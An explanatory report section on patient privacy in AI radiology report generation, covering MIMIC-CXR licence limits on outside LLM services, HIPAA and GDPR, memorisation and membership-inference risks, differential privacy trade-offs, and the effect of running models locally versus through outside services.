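### Can researchers send reports to outside models?

Many of the experiments on curation and preference tuning used GPT-4 or GPT-4o to edit or judge text based on MIMIC-CXR, which PhysioNet distributes. Applicants for MIMIC data must complete a course on research with human subjects and sign a data use agreement, according to the MIMIC website. PhysioNet's licence (2026) forbids users from trying to identify patients, sharing access or using the data for anything except scientific research. A hospital therefore could not load MIMIC reports into a retrieval store for everyday care under this licence.

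The agreement also prohibits sending the data to third parties through online services. PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) applied this prohibition to OpenAI's own service and to ChatGPT. It suggested using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service instead, if researchers opted out of human review.

In its later notice, *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), PhysioNet strongly recommends local models and endorses no outside service. Researchers who use one must check that it does not keep the data, train on it or allow human review of it. PhysioNet warns that even a promise of "zero data retention" may not be enough, because a service may still log or cache text.

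Projects can avoid this problem by using open models. *VividMed*, for example, used Llama 3 70B to clean reports. Idoko and colleagues also used an open model. They had credentialed access to MIMIC-CXR and did not redistribute the generated reports, which others can regenerate under PhysioNet's terms. Nearly all the outputs written with retrieved reports in the prompt contained copied passages, so publishing them would have meant publishing parts of MIMIC-CXR.

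The restrictions extend to trained models. In its *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024), PhysioNet asks researchers to treat any model derived from MIMIC as sensitive and to share it only on PhysioNet, under the same agreement as the data. In practice, some models are shared more freely. For example, the TorchXRayVision library offers a classifier trained on MIMIC-CXR as a public download.

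### What do HIPAA and the GDPR require?

Privacy law covers a hospital's own reports, although PhysioNet's terms do not. *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026) explains how US and EU law apply to leaks from models.

In the US, HIPAA protects identifiable health information held by hospitals and by their business associates, the companies that handle it for them. A hospital needs a contract with such a company before sending it reports. HIPAA no longer restricts the data once the hospital has de-identified it in one of two ways. A qualified expert can document that the risk of identification is very small, or the hospital can remove 18 kinds of identifier, provided it does not actually know that the remaining information could identify someone. If a model starts to reproduce recognisable patient details, the hospital may no longer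 be able to claim that it doesn't know this, but the law on this is unsettled.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is broader, covering any information that someone could reasonably link to a person, and it sets stricter rules for health data. It usually still covers a record after a code replaces the name, and it exempts only anonymous data. The woman's report might count as personal data even without her name, because few people of her age have lost a lung to tuberculosis.

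Under the GDPR, the hospital needs a lawful basis for using a patient's report. It must also limit the purposes for which it uses the data, collect no more than it needs, keep the data secure and, in some cases, erase them on request. Drafting a report on her own X-ray is part of her care, but using her old report to train a model, or to help write another patient's report, is a further purpose the hospital must justify. Training-free decoding needs no such further use, which is probably its clearest legal advantage. The EU's AI Act adds duties to manage risk but sets no limit on how much training data a model may memorise.

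### What do training-free methods leave exposed?

A training-free method does not change its base model's weights, so any patient data the model has memorised stays in them. Adding CCD to LLaVA-Rad, for example, does not remove any data that LLaVA-Rad has memorised about MIMIC-CXR patients.

CCD also needs a disease classifier, and its default one comes from the TorchXRayVision library. Knolle and colleagues attacked two classifiers from that library, with an AUC of 0.61 on the CheXpert classifier and 0.65 on the MIMIC-CXR one. The attack did not need a graphics processor or access to the training data. Some of its success may come from telling the two hospitals' images apart, because the researchers used images from each dataset as the non-members when attacking the classifier trained on the other.

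These classifiers are already public, so a hospital that adopts CCD adds no risk for the patients whose X-rays were used to train them. If the hospital instead trained its own classifier on its 100,000 X-rays, it would create a new risk for its own patients.

Memorisation can also make the classifier less accurate. A follow-up study, *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026), compared classifiers trained with and without a patient's earlier records. Training on the earlier records shifted predictions for the patient's later records towards their earlier state of health, in some cases by more than 70 percentage points. When patients returned with a new condition, the classifiers that had trained on their old records missed it more often.

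Suppose the classifier was trained on the woman's earlier X-rays, none of which showed an effusion, and she now has one. The classifier may give the effusion too low a score, and CCD would then be less likely to correct a draft that leaves it out. The paper calls the number of missed diagnoses in its simulations modest. The problem affects only patients whose records were in the training data, but de-identification makes it hard for a hospital to tell who they are.

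The prompt also remains exposed, since an outside service would receive the new X-ray and often the reason for the scan.

### What do the defences cost?

De-identification takes few resources but is incomplete. Li and colleagues checked 200 outputs by hand and found 30 details that their detection tool had missed. Twenty-three were only the patient's sex, which identifies nobody by itself. They also found 98 sensitive details that the standard definitions do not cover, such as a history of drug use or a family death. Removing all such details from radiology reports would also remove findings that the model needs to learn.

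Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. If D and D′ are training sets that differ by one record, and S is any set of possible trained models, the training procedure must satisfy

P(model from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(model from D′ is in S) + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. With ε = 1, adding the woman's report can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from δ. Developers usually provide this protection by limiting each record's effect on a training step and adding random noise.

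The noise can make the model worse. One of the researchers says in a statement from their university, TUM (2026), that the changes do not affect the model's calculations. But in *M^4I*, differential privacy with ε = 1.3 cut the ROUGE-L score of a model that captions everyday photographs by 40%, from 0.245 to 0.147. A similar loss in a report-writing model could cause more hallucinations than the other methods remove.

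A guarantee that covers each record is weaker for a patient with several records. If the woman has ten X-rays in the training set, a guarantee of ε = 1 per record becomes about ε = 10 for all ten together, which raises the bound e^ε from about 2.7 to about 22,000. In tests on heart recordings, *Memorisation bias in medical AI* found that protection per record left many later predictions affected even at ε = 1. Protection per patient almost eliminated the effect, but the researchers did this by keeping only one recording from each patient, which discards a lot of training data.

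In federated training, each hospital trains on its own records and shares only model updates. The records stay at the hospital, but Knolle and colleagues point out that federated training does not protect against attacks on the finished model.

Limiting who can query a model is a simpler defence, because these attacks need access to its outputs. This has little downside if the hospital uses the model only internally, but it rules out releasing the weights for other hospitals to use. Running the model locally keeps prompts away from outside companies, and the hardware is affordable, but it does not stop leaks between patients. Tonekaboni and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital whose model, fine-tuned on identifiable records, inserts one patient's name and a phone number into another's discharge note.

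### Does the advantage come from the route or from where the model runs?

The route determines how many other patients' records the system uses. Where the model runs determines whether an outside company receives them.

| Route | Model runs on the hospital's computers | Model runs on an outside service |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining or preference tuning | Reports stay inside, and the weights may retain traces of them | The company receives the training reports and every new X-ray |
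| Retrieval | The store and prompts stay inside, and staff may see other patients' details | The company receives every new X-ray and the old reports that the search selects |
| Training-free methods | Only the new patient's data enter the system | The company receives every new X-ray |

The choice of route affects data exposure most when an outside company runs the model. If the hospital writes 100,000 reports a year and retrieves three old ones for each, it sends the company 300,000 copies of other patients' reports along with the 100,000 new X-rays. With a local model, those copies stay inside the hospital.

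CCD and visual contrastive decoding need the model's full logits, so a hospital normally has to run the model itself or rent a server. Part of the privacy advantage that Zhang and colleagues claim for CCD therefore comes from local hosting, which would protect a fine-tuned model or a retrieval store just as well. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on its own computers and kept the weights private would disclose less to outsiders than one that used training-free prompting through a commercial service.
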